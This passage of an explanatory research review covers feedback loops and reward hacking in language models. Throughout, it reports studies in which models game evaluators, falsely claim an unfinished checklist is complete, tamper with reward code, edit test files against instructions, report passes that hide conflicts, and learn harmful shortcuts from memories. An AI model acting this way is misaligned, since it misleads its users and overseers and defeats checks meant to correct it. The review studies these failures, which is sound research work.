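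The loop did improve some things. When GPT-3.5 had to write a text containing about 30 given concepts, the share of its texts that included all of them rose from roughly 2% to 20% by the fifth round, then levelled off. The model's own estimate had risen faster from the start. Translations also became more fluent by another automatic measure, while their accuracy stayed the same.

Part of the problem may be that a model revising its own work keeps moving it towards the style it overrates. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations in their own style, quality dropped but their self-bias rose.

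The most useful comparison kept the feedback format and changed the evaluator. InstructScore, a separate feedback model, could see the reference translation but, like the self-feedback, gave only the location, type and severity of each error, not the correction. Quality measured by BLEURT improved from round to round for all three models, and self-bias was much lower. In the example with the mice, the human score went from −11 to −2 to −1. InstructScore and BLEURT both rely on the reference, so the automatic scores make this version look somewhat better than it was. Even so, InstructScore's feedback led to real improvement, while self-feedback in the same format had only appeared to.

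### Tweets that gain engagement and toxicity

In the experiment by Pan, Jones and colleagues, the Twitter agent was told only how simulated users had responded to its tweets, with no critic explaining what makes a good tweet.

Toxicity rose along with engagement, but this was a side effect rather than gaming, because a perfectly accurate measure of engagement would have led to the same tweets. In the essay experiment, by contrast, the judge and the raters scored the same quality with the same rubric, and their scores diverged.

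Pan, Jones and colleagues distinguish output-refinement, in which feedback changes what the model writes, from policy-refinement, in which it changes the model's general course of action. *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a talk on their paper, reports that both grow with more rounds of feedback, and that neither better prompts nor larger models solve the problem. The result for larger models is compatible with GPT-4's smaller gap on essays, because a stronger model may judge an essay more accurately and still write toxic text when the task is to increase engagement.

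Verbal feedback could help more here than in the essay loop. A critic could warn about toxicity, provided someone had asked it to check, whereas a count of likes can't convey such a warning.

### Experiments with newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 resemble the essay experiment, though most use scientific papers instead of essays. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor of 984 conference submissions. In each of ten rounds, the reviewer assessed a paper and the editor revised it in response. The editor received one of three sets of instructions. As a baseline, the reviewer also scored the unedited papers ten times.

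| Instructions to the editor | Score rose (%) | Unchanged (%) | Score fell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1 | 44.7 | 28.2 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36.0 | 41.7 | 22.4 |
| Substantial changes neither forbidden nor invited | 30.6 | 44.1 | 25.3 |
| Anything goes, including invented evidence | 35.6 | 35.9 | 28.5 |

The first row shows that more than a quarter of the papers got a higher score without being changed, so the headline figure of 36% overstates the effect of editing. Cosmetic edits still had a small but statistically significant effect. Allowing the editor to invent evidence did not produce larger gains. The editor mostly added material on methods instead of making up results, and Hatzel and colleagues suspect that safety training held it back or that its additions made the papers inconsistent.

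A rise in Ĵ after purely cosmetic edits may be a sign of gaming, but it may also reflect clearer writing, which is a real improvement. No human reviewers read the edited papers, so there is no J to compare with the rise in Ĵ.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes a human check. Its current version uses reviewer models from 2026, and a different model revises the papers. With GPT-5.5 as reviewer, the average score of low-scoring human-written papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29 out of 10 after one revision. Some of that gain may be chance, since papers picked for their low scores tend to score higher the second time even without revision.

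Annotators then looked at complaints that appeared in the first review but not the second. Of the 174 that a change to the text could have fixed, the revision had addressed 81. This is a sign of genuine improvement, as Li and colleagues say, but the other 93 complaints, more than half, disappeared without a fix. This need not be gaming, because reviewers don't raise the same points every time. It does show that a complaint's disappearance is poor evidence that the fault has been fixed, so a loop that stops when the critic has no more objections may leave faults in the text.

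Having a model polish 40% of a human-written paper without changing its content also raised these scores, from an average of 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the acceptance threshold of 6. A judge and an author can share blind spots even when they are different models. *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing that mixes languages, compared evaluators' scores with human ones. In one comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol overrated its own texts by 0.45 points more than those of other model families, and texts by its relatives GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Terra by 0.52 points more. Replacing the judge with another model from the author's family may therefore not help much.

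Some revision loops fail without gaming. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into web code. The same model then listed errors in the result and used the list to try again, seven times. An exact comparison with the correct code gave each result a score from 0 to 1. On 476 financial tables, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with 42% of tables getting worse and 24% getting better. On 272 tables from other documents, the average barely changed.

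The model damaged good tables because it was asked to change them. When Kim removed the error list and left only a general instruction to improve, the average loss on 99 tables was the same. Some of the judge's comments were also wrong. In one case the judge flagged a correctly placed row label, and the generator turned it into a heading across the whole table, apparently because both models shared a bias toward a layout that the correct code didn't follow. The judge's scores were also too erratic to be much of a target, with ties in 49% of comparisons between different versions of the same financial table.

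Current models still follow bad feedback when it is definite enough. *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code over several turns, gave models incorrect test cases and found that even the latest ones often changed their programs to satisfy the tests. This feedback was a test result rather than a critic's opinion.

### Words, scores or both

Two recent experiments vary the form of the feedback while keeping much of the evaluation the same. *CriticGEC* (2026) trained a critic for correcting Chinese grammar and compared its full critiques with a version that revealed only whether the answer was right. Full critiques raised the generator's score on one test set from 19.0 to 46.4. With only the verdict, the generator found slightly more errors but made many more false corrections, because the verdict didn't show where the errors were. Full critiques from an untrained critic led to worse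 results than having no critic.

Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, came closer to isolating the effect of the words. Seven models revised translations after reading feedback that always contained the same score, main issue and recommendation, and differed only in supporting detail. Revisions averaged 83.3 out of 100 on an automatic quality measure after short feedback and 80.7 after long feedback, and short feedback did better in all 42 combinations of model and language pair. The original translations averaged about 83.5, so on average short feedback left quality roughly unchanged and long feedback lowered it. A second attempt with no feedback gained 0.4 points on a smaller sample.

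More detailed feedback can therefore lead to worse revisions even when the verdict stays the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail gives the model more things to change. But the generator saw a score in every version, and no version gave it the score alone.

Neither experiment tracked whether the evaluator's own scores rose as quality fell, so neither measured gaming. The loops that could reveal it differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to settle anything:

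| Experiment | What the generator read | Which revisions continued | Independent measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, He and colleagues, essays | Comments and scores | All | Human ratings |
| Xu, Zhu and colleagues, translation | Error list with severity labels | Those with a better self-score | BLEURT and a small human check |
| Kim, tables | Error list | All | Comparison with the correct table |
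| Liu and colleagues, translation | A score with a short or long comment | One round only | Automatic quality measures |

No published experiment appears to have repeated the essay study with current models and human raters. None appears to have measured gaming while varying whether the generator receives verbal feedback, scores, or both from the same evaluator.

This experiment would be small. The essay judge already writes both comments and scores, so the software could withhold either from the author. Using the same 23 essays, three versions of the feedback and five revisions would produce 345 new essays to rate, fewer than Pan, He and colleagues collected for either model. The judge would still score every draft in all three versions, and a fresh copy of the judge would score them again without the history. If the gap were as wide with the scores hidden, comments alone would be enough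 to produce gaming.

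## Can written reflection lead a model to loopholes?

Written reflection can lead a model to loopholes, at least when no honest answer earns a high score. In a 2024 experiment, models read their score, wrote about how to improve, and tried again. They found loopholes that they almost never used in a single attempt. The experiment didn't include the same loop without the written reflection, so it can't show how much the reflection contributed. Newer tests often include an honest solution as well as a loophole. Models game these tests a lot, but there is little sign that asking them to reflect consistently raises or lowers the amount of gaming.

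### The checklist experiment

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) used five tasks that Denison and colleagues (2024) had designed to reward misbehaviour. In one of them, a user has started an expensive training experiment and asks the model whether everything on the launch checklist was done. The model can search the user's files, where it finds that some of the items assigned to it are unfinished. It gets a reward of 1 if it claims that the list is complete and −1 otherwise.

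After a low reward, the software showed the model the number and told it to reflect on how it could do better. The model then tried again in the same conversation, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in context. The loop resembles Reflexion, which also has a model explain a failure in writing before it retries.

With reflection, GPT-4o-mini gamed the task in 2% of 512 conversations, compared with none of 10,240 single attempts. GPT-4o gamed it in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. With reflection, the rate was as high as 97% for o1-preview, the strongest model, although the researchers ran only 32 conversations with it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also found the loopholes in three easier tasks, one of which rewarded them for overrating bad poems. Neither model passed the fifth task, which required it to tamper with its own reward function.

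In one published transcript, a version of GPT-4o-mini that had already trained on two easier tasks first reports honestly that the checklist is incomplete. After receiving a low reward, it writes a plan to deceive the user, and on its second attempt it reports that everything is done. McKee-Reid and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, and other transcripts are less clear. In some, the model tries to finish the missing items despite a statement in the prompt that it is too late to do so.

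### What reflection adds to a score

A reward of −1 shows that the attempt failed but not why. The model might have read the wrong file, put its answer in the wrong format or missed an item, or the reward might favour a false report. When the model reflects, it searches through such explanations, picks one, turns it into a plan and tests it on the next attempt. Reflexion relies on the same process to repair programs, but nothing in the process restricts the model to honest repairs.

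The prompt made the search harder to get right. It described the reward as favouring helpful, harmless and honest answers, so a low reward for an honest report was misleading evidence that the report was wrong. The instruction to do better also discouraged the model from concluding that its answer was fine and the reward was faulty. Huang and colleagues saw a milder form of this when instructing models to find problems with an answer led them to change correct ones.

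In the swimming-pool example, the critic told the generator which facts to invent. Here the evaluator gave no advice, and the model wrote its own. Hiding an evaluator's reasons may therefore not prevent gaming for long, because a model that can retry can work out from the score what the evaluator favours.

Written accounts can also make a loophole look legitimate. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents faced a test that contradicted the specification. Qwen edited the test file in 18 episodes despite an instruction not to, and described the edit as a repair. Another model changed its program until the bad test passed, then reported that all the tests passed, which was true but left out the conflict. These models wrote their accounts after the act, but if a model reread such an account before its next attempt, it would find a record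 of a bug fix instead of a broken rule.

### Repetition, failure or reflection?

Extra attempts alone can't explain the checklist result. GPT-4o-mini had no successes in 10,240 tries, so its true success rate is very likely below 3/10,240, or about 0.03%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success less than 0.3% of the time, well short of the 2% that McKee-Reid and colleagues measured. At o1-mini's rate of 1.1%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 10% of the time.

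But besides extra attempts, the loop added a record of past failures, a visible reward and a written reflection. McKee-Reid and colleagues compared only the full loop with single attempts. To isolate the effect of reflection, they would have needed a version in which the model saw its failures and rewards and tried again without being told to reflect. Imitation looks unlikely as an alternative explanation. Kwon and colleagues found that models in a numeric loop improved mostly by imitating earlier attempts, but here the earlier attempts had all failed, so imitating them would have produced more honest reports.

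Failure feedback can increase gaming without any request for reflection. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of programming problems so that no program could both follow the specification and pass. When models could submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. The same feedback raised the pass rate on the unaltered problems from 80% to 83%. The rise in cheating is modest. Many of these models also reason before they answer, so they may have reflected without being asked.

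Repeated failure may also change a model's behaviour more directly. Anthropic researchers identified patterns of activity related to desperation inside a Claude model, and found that artificially strengthening them made the model more likely to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve. According to The Decoder, the patterns grew steadily stronger after failed attempts to write a function within an unrealistic time limit. Strengthening a "calm" pattern reduced the cheating. If something similar happened in the checklist task, the low rewards would have encouraged gaming even if the model had written nothing about them.

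The conversation history can affect cheating more than written notes about it do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents a second problem after they had seen a cheat accepted on the first. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Those notes weren't reflections on a failure, so the result doesn't apply directly to the checklist experiment, but it is a reason to doubt that the reflections caused the whole effect there.

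*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran the missing comparison on ordinary computer tasks. Every method started from the same first attempt and had up to five more. Reflexion did better than retrying without memory in four of six combinations of model and task set, and worse in the other two. In a simulated online shop, Reflexion raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%.

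Bai and colleagues attribute the losses to reflections narrowing the search. In one case, the stored account of a failed purchase kept the agent on the wrong product through all six attempts, while a plain retry happened to choose a different product and succeeded at once. In another test, on 134 household tasks, retrying with reflections solved 15 tasks that plain retries missed but missed 13 that plain retries solved. None of these experiments tested for gaming, but they suggest that the first explanation a model writes matters a great deal, whether it points to an honest fix or to a loophole.

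### Training on the successful attempts

In a second experiment, McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini with expert iteration, which samples many attempts, keeps those with a high reward and trains the model to imitate them. They trained it on four tasks in order of difficulty, from agreeing with a user's philosophical views to the harder version of the checklist. They then tested it on the fifth task, which it had not trained on. In that task, the user asks how many rounds of training have taken place, which no file records, and the model has access to a mock version of the code that sets its reward.

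One version of the experiment collected training data from single attempts, and the other from conversations with up to five attempts and reflections in between. Both had the same limit on generated text. The final tests allowed only one attempt, with no reflection. The model trained on data from the conversations with reflection tampered with its reward function in two of three training runs, though rarely, while the model trained on single attempts never did.

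The number of gamed examples available for training shows where reflection helped:

| Training task | Single attempts, three runs | With reflection, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's philosophy | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Checklist, easier version | –, –, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Checklist, harder version | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

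On the easiest task, reflection mostly used up text that could have gone into more attempts. It became useful once gaming was rare. A dash means the run had already stopped because the model produced too few gamed examples to continue.

The incomplete runs, shown as dashes, also weaken the comparison. Only one of the three single-attempt runs completed all four tasks, against two of the three with reflection, so part of the difference may come from how much gaming the model had practised. The complete single-attempt run trained on more examples of the harder checklist than either of the others and still produced no tampering, but one run is weak evidence. McKee-Reid and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about full-scale training from one small model and three runs.

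Reflection could still plausibly lead a model to a rare success, which training then makes more likely on the first attempt. Newer methods do something similar for ordinary tasks. *R³L* (2026) has a model reflect on a failure and retry, then stores the successful retry for training without the guidance that led to it. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) rewards only the words of the reflection when the retry succeeds. Both reinforce real corrections when the checker is reliable, but if the checker accepts a trick, *R³L* could teach the model the trick without the explanation behind it, and *Reflect, Retry, Reward* could reward the explanation that led to it.

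### When an honest solution exists

In the checklist task, a model can earn a high reward only by gaming. An honest report never ended the loop, however often the model repeated it. The gaming rate is therefore also the success rate, and a model that is better at finding whatever raises its reward will game more. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that Denison and colleagues got similar results when training also rewarded ordinary good behaviour, but that version didn't use reflection.

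Much of the gaming in such tasks may occur because models have no honest alternative. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a faulty problem for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Agents also game tasks when they could do the work honestly. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), seven agents built prediction models and improved them in a loop, guided by a score on a public test set. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their past values instead of predicting them. This raised the public score but did not help on a hidden test with new users. A model that didn't use this shortcut could still predict part of the result. Language-model judges found gaming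 in 82.5% of decisions on this task and 72.5% on another that could also be done honestly.

Prasad and colleagues then asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment in writing as they logged it. Gaming occurred in 40 of 71 runs with this reflection (56.3%) and 35 of 63 without it (55.6%). Unlike in the checklist loop, the agents reflected on whether their methods were valid rather than on how to raise a score. Agents in most of the gamed runs already showed some awareness of the shortcut, so a lack of reflection probably did not lead them to use it.

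A similar experiment had more erratic results. The study of self-improving code agents, which Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, include as an appendix, ran loops of 100 steps on two sets of optimisation problems. In some versions, the model occasionally reviewed the history of its edits and scores for signs of gaming. The study counted a run as gaming if the visible score improved but a hidden, more realistic test did not:

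| When the model reviewed its work | Graphics-processor code (%) | Scheduling, packing and similar problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After a clear rise in the visible score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Chance probably explains part of the pattern, since the second set had only ten problems and it is hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps would help when 10% and 20% did not. Still, the table shows that a written review can't be relied on to reduce gaming, even when the model has instructions to look for it.

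Other tests let models learn from experience without asking them to write reflections. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in one continuous conversation. The models could win honestly or open a hidden file that contained the answer. Two of the five models in the wider study never opened it in this setting. The other three often did so only after several wins and losses, and once a model had opened the file, it almost always did so again. This may be partly because the conversation now contained the file's location, which made the file easier to open.

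In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models examples of another agent's code, some of which tricked the test software into reporting a pass, and then gave them new problems to solve. With three examples, GPT-5.5 copied the trick in only 0.8% of first submissions. When its first submission failed, it read the error report and tried again, and it used the trick on 14.5% of those problems. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.8% and 12.8%.

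The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only problems the model failed on its first attempt and counts any gamed submission over several rounds. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell from 51.5% to 26.6%, presumably in part because many of its gamed programs passed on the first attempt and never reached the feedback stage. Still, a model that ignores a loophole on its first attempt may use it after a failure, so a test that stops at the first attempt can miss gaming.

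### Stronger models and the two kinds of ability

Stronger models gamed the checklist task more often and after fewer rounds of reflection, but in the essay experiment, GPT-4 showed a smaller gap between its scores and human ratings than GPT-3.5 did. These results are compatible because the two loops test different abilities. The essay loop used one model as both author and judge, so using a stronger model also improved the judging. The checklist task used the same reward rule for every model, so a stronger model couldn't make the rule more accurate but could work out more quickly what the rule rewarded.

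For a task with a fixed evaluator and a clear finishing line, a rough way to combine the relevant factors is

$$P(\text{gaming}) = (1-h)\,f\,w$$

where h is the chance that the model succeeds honestly, f is the chance that it finds a loophole if it doesn't, and w is the chance that it uses a loophole it has found. Suppose that a weaker model has h = 0.3 and f = 0.1, a stronger one has h = 0.95 and f = 0.8, and w is 0.5 for both. The weaker model games 3.5% of the time and the stronger one 2%. If the task has no honest solution, h is zero for both, and the rates become 5% and 40%. The numbers are invented, but they show how one change of model can reduce gaming on ordinary tasks and greatly increase it on impossible ones.

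Several results fit this account. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write code for graphics processors, reported frequent gaming in a small model that often couldn't write a correct program, and switched to a stronger base model to prevent it. In the main SpecBench experiments, agents built whole programs from a specification. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. Most of those failures came from programs whose parts didn't work together, not from deliberate tricks. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tasks.

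More capable models don't always game more, because their willingness to do so also matters. Newer, more capable Claude models cheated less on the impossible tasks than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found less gaming among more capable Anthropic reasoning models, while o4-mini and GPT-5 gamed more often on ambiguous problems, though there were only nine of these. *EvilGenie* also suggests that gaming may be moving to harder tasks as models improve, rather than disappearing.

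The formula also assumes that an honest success ends the search, which isn't true when the score can always go higher. In one SpecBench run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent later wrote a fake compiler that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those but none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the fake compiler because its visible score was higher.

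## What happens when lessons from feedback are stored as instructions?

A lesson stored in a model's instructions applies to every later input, including a lesson about how to score well with a flawed evaluator. In one production system, a rewritten prompt more than tripled a judge's pass rate without improving the work. People can often read such an instruction and delete it, which they can't do with a change to the weights. But they can't always tell from the text what effect it will have, and anyone who can tamper with the feedback can influence the instructions.

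### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is a program that improves a system's standing instructions by trial and error (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). In a loop, one model does the task and another, the reflection model, rewrites the first model's prompt. The weights of both stay fixed.

Suppose a system starts with the instruction "Summarise the article" and its evaluator is the pool critic, which gives higher scores to detailed summaries but has no access to the articles. GEPA runs the system on a small batch of training articles. For each summary, a feedback function returns a score and text, here the critic's comments. The reflection model uses the current prompt, a record of what the system did, the scores and the comments to diagnose what went wrong and write a new prompt. The new prompt might include a rule that a summary of a council decision must give the vote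 count and the cost.

GEPA then runs the system on the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score rises, the prompt joins a pool of candidates and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set. Otherwise GEPA discards the prompt, even if the diagnosis was sensible. The pool critic rewards invented figures as readily as real ones, so the new rule would probably stay.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how it chooses which prompt to rewrite next. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two validation tasks, B scores 0.5 on both, and C scores 0.3 and 0.8. GEPA picks either A or C, because each has the best score on one task, and ignores B, although B's average is nearly as high. Prompts that lead on more tasks are more likely to be chosen. This keeps the search from rewriting only one prompt that scored well early, but it also means that a prompt whose exploit works on only a few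 inputs can remain a candidate. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which uses numeric rewards to update the weights. The model was Qwen3 8B, and the figures are scores on new questions:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
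| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. This is good evidence that a model can learn a lot from relatively few attempts when it can read about them. But GEPA's reflection model read error messages and lists of failed criteria that GRPO never received, so this isn't a clean comparison of verbal feedback with numeric reward.

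The table also can't show whether either method gamed its evaluator, because the same metric guided the search and measured the result. Testing on new questions shows whether a prompt has memorised the old ones, but a prompt that exploits a weakness in the metric can exploit it on the new questions too.

### TextGrad and the gradient metaphor

*TextGrad* (2024) is an earlier method for systems made of several model calls. It is named after the gradient, which in ordinary training is a calculation of how each weight should change to reduce the error. TextGrad replaces this calculation with written criticism. A language model comments on the final output, then works backwards through the system. It writes how each earlier component should change, given how later components used it and what criticism they received. For example, if a research assistant gives a vague answer, criticism of the answer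 can lead to criticism of the search query that found the wrong page.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea of a textual gradient to a 2023 method called Automatic Prompt Optimization. The metaphor is too strong, because a small enough step down a real gradient reduces the error, but following a written criticism may not. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), Melcer, Chen and colleagues found that these methods often improve performance, but that the analogy with gradients doesn't accurately explain their behavior.

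In Agrawal and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad raised the average over the six tasks from 53.0 to 59.1, and GEPA raised it to 65.2.

### Words propose, scores decide

Prompt optimisers usually test an edit before keeping it, because a diagnosis can sound right and still lead to a worse prompt. SkillOpt, for example, edits a document of written skills and tests each edit on held-out tasks. Its developers observed that "plausible textual diagnoses can still hurt", according to *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), a paper on automating chip-design software. In the production systems that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes, a language model reviewed each proposed edit, and six of the edits it approved lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

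GEPA spends most of its attempts on validation, which produces scores for selecting prompts but no text to learn from. On four tasks, Agrawal and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite next. Always choosing the highest-scoring prompt, much as TextGrad does, raised the average by 6.1 points, while GEPA's own rule raised it by 12.4 points. So about half of GEPA's gain on these tasks came from how it used the scores, although its success is often cited as evidence for learning from words.

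Gaming can also enter through both the text feedback, which guides the edits, and the score, which helps decide which edits to keep. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) uses GEPA with a score that combines several measures, and its text feedback includes a judge's reasons for marking down the weakest citations. These reasons can help the reflection model find real faults. If the judge is biased, they can also help the model find that bias, and the score will then favour keeping an edit that exploits it.

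### Gaming in a production system

The clearest cases come from Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which covers months of automatic prompt rewriting for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. An optimiser edited the prompts, and software generally kept edits that didn't lower the pass rate on the training cases.

In the first case, the optimiser opened every explanation with keywords the judge favoured, although nobody had told it about them. The judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers, and the share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision did not improve.

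The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. A single set of cases would need at least 65 members to produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, but the compliance suites, which scored explanations in this way, had at most 19. The judge must therefore have scored different numbers of explanations before and after the change, and Wahi doesn't give either number.

In a second case, a judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings, and the software that read its answers silently filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser promoted the empty prompt as the best so far. A person found the problem during an audit.

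Making no judgement can produce a smaller error than judging poorly. If experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4 and the judge rates them 4, 4 and 5, the average error is 1.33. A constant 3 has an average error of 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. The placeholder may well have been an accident, such as a model abbreviating a long text it was supposed to copy. It survived because the score improved, so a loop can end up gaming its evaluator even when no written diagnosis suggested doing so.

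In the third case, software that imported the human reviewers' decisions wrongly marked some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. When the system correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser treated the system as too strict and deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved agreement with the labels but made the system worse at checking contracts. Wahi classes this as a loss of capability rather than an exploit. It is still gaming by the broader definition, since the proxy improved without any improvement in the work, but the optimiser was fitting incorrect labels rather than exploiting a judge's preferences.

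All of this evidence comes from one author's account of private systems that nobody else can rerun. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most of them fewer than 20, and every pass rate comes from a single run with one family of models. This evidence shows that such failures happen and how, but it can't show how often.

### Lessons stored without a test

Some systems save past experience for later use without such a test. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gave seven leading models hand-written memories of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request, in 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good feedback before but now harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested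 deep breathing to a user who had been shot. No model made any of these mistakes without the memories.

The researchers wrote the memories to contain a tempting pattern, so the 60% doesn't estimate how often this would occur in ordinary use. In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B built up its memories naturally over 100 conversations. The agent behaved well until about the fiftieth, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its rate of harmful answers had risen sharply by the sixtieth conversation.

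The agent generalised this lesson from one favourable rating, and no score was used to select it from among alternatives. Removing the numeric test from a prompt optimiser therefore wouldn't make stored lessons safe. Telling models that the memories were only for reference reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%, which suggests they follow stored experience even after a warning.

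### Reading the strategy in the prompt

Stored text has an advantage over weights if people can find the gaming by reading it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this with three tasks whose rewards contained deliberate loopholes:

| Task | Loophole in the reward | Example of a rule that GEPA found |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Half the questions contain a hint at a wrong answer, and only that answer earns the reward | Pick the option with a black square next to it |
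| Users with delusional ideas | Agreeing earns the reward, but only with users who trust AI | Support trusting users' ideas and refute sceptical users' ideas |
| Chains of words that form common phrases | The grader also reads the model's criticism of its own chain | Call every link valid and never express doubt |

GEPA rewrote the prompt of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 as the reflection model. In the basic loop, the reflection model saw the inputs, the answers and a numeric reward for each answer, but no written criticism. It put the lessons into words itself, as the models did in the checklist experiment when they had to work out why they had scored −1.

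Optimisation generally raised the reward and lowered an independent measure of quality. One prompt for the second task instructed the model to classify each user as a believer or a sceptic from past conversations, and never to question a believer's ideas. With this prompt, the model agreed with the delusions of 92% of the trusting users. It scored 0.83 on the flawed reward and 0.46 on a measure that gave points for realistic explanations and similar qualities and deducted them for agreeing with the delusion.

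Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model with reinforcement learning and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the loophole. Among models that gamed often, the optimised prompts described the strategy more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. The difference was largest in the word-chain task, where trained models that gamed more than 60% of the time mentioned the strategy in their reasoning for only about 1% of the gamed answers.

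The corresponding figure for prompts was 93%, but those prompts came from versions of GEPA that told the reflection model to look for loopholes and write them down. Without that instruction, the reflection models seemed to avoid suggesting gaming. Only one of nine runs on the word-chain task reached a gaming rate above 60%, and its prompts revealed the strategy used in 32% of its gamed answers. That is much higher than 1%, but one run can't establish how readable an ordinary optimiser's prompts would be.

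The choice of tasks also favoured prompts. Biddulph and Carroll picked loopholes that a model can exploit without reasoning, because reasoning is least likely to reveal them. They expect prompts to have no special advantage for complicated programming exploits, which models often discuss openly as they work. How often gaming is detected in the reasoning also depends on the judge. For the models that gamed the second task most, GPT-5 found the strategy in the reasoning behind 45% of gamed answers, and Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it in about 75%.

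### Deleting the offending text

Once people have found the strategy, they can try to remove it. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete the parts of each prompt that led to gaming and keep the rest. Across the tasks, gaming became less common, the independent measure of quality rose, and the flawed reward fell. In one example, the original prompt had separate rules for trusting and sceptical users. The edited version kept the rules for sceptics, such as explaining that there is no scientific evidence, and applied them to everyone.

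The editor needed to know what to look for. These are the averages for the word-chain task:

| Prompt | Answers that gamed the grader (%) | Independent quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After optimisation | 47 | 0.39 |
| Edited with a description of the loophole | 25 | 0.49 |
| Edited with only a general definition of gaming | 43 | 0.41 |

With the general definition, Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that every user in this task asks for criticism of the answer. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one, presumably because a rule to copy an answer from a hint looks suspicious to anyone. Reading a prompt is therefore most useful to someone who also knows what users will ask.

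A bad rule can be hard to spot among useless ones in a long prompt. Biddulph and Carroll could cut prompts to less than half their length, keep at least 95% of the reward, and see the gaming strategy as clearly as before.

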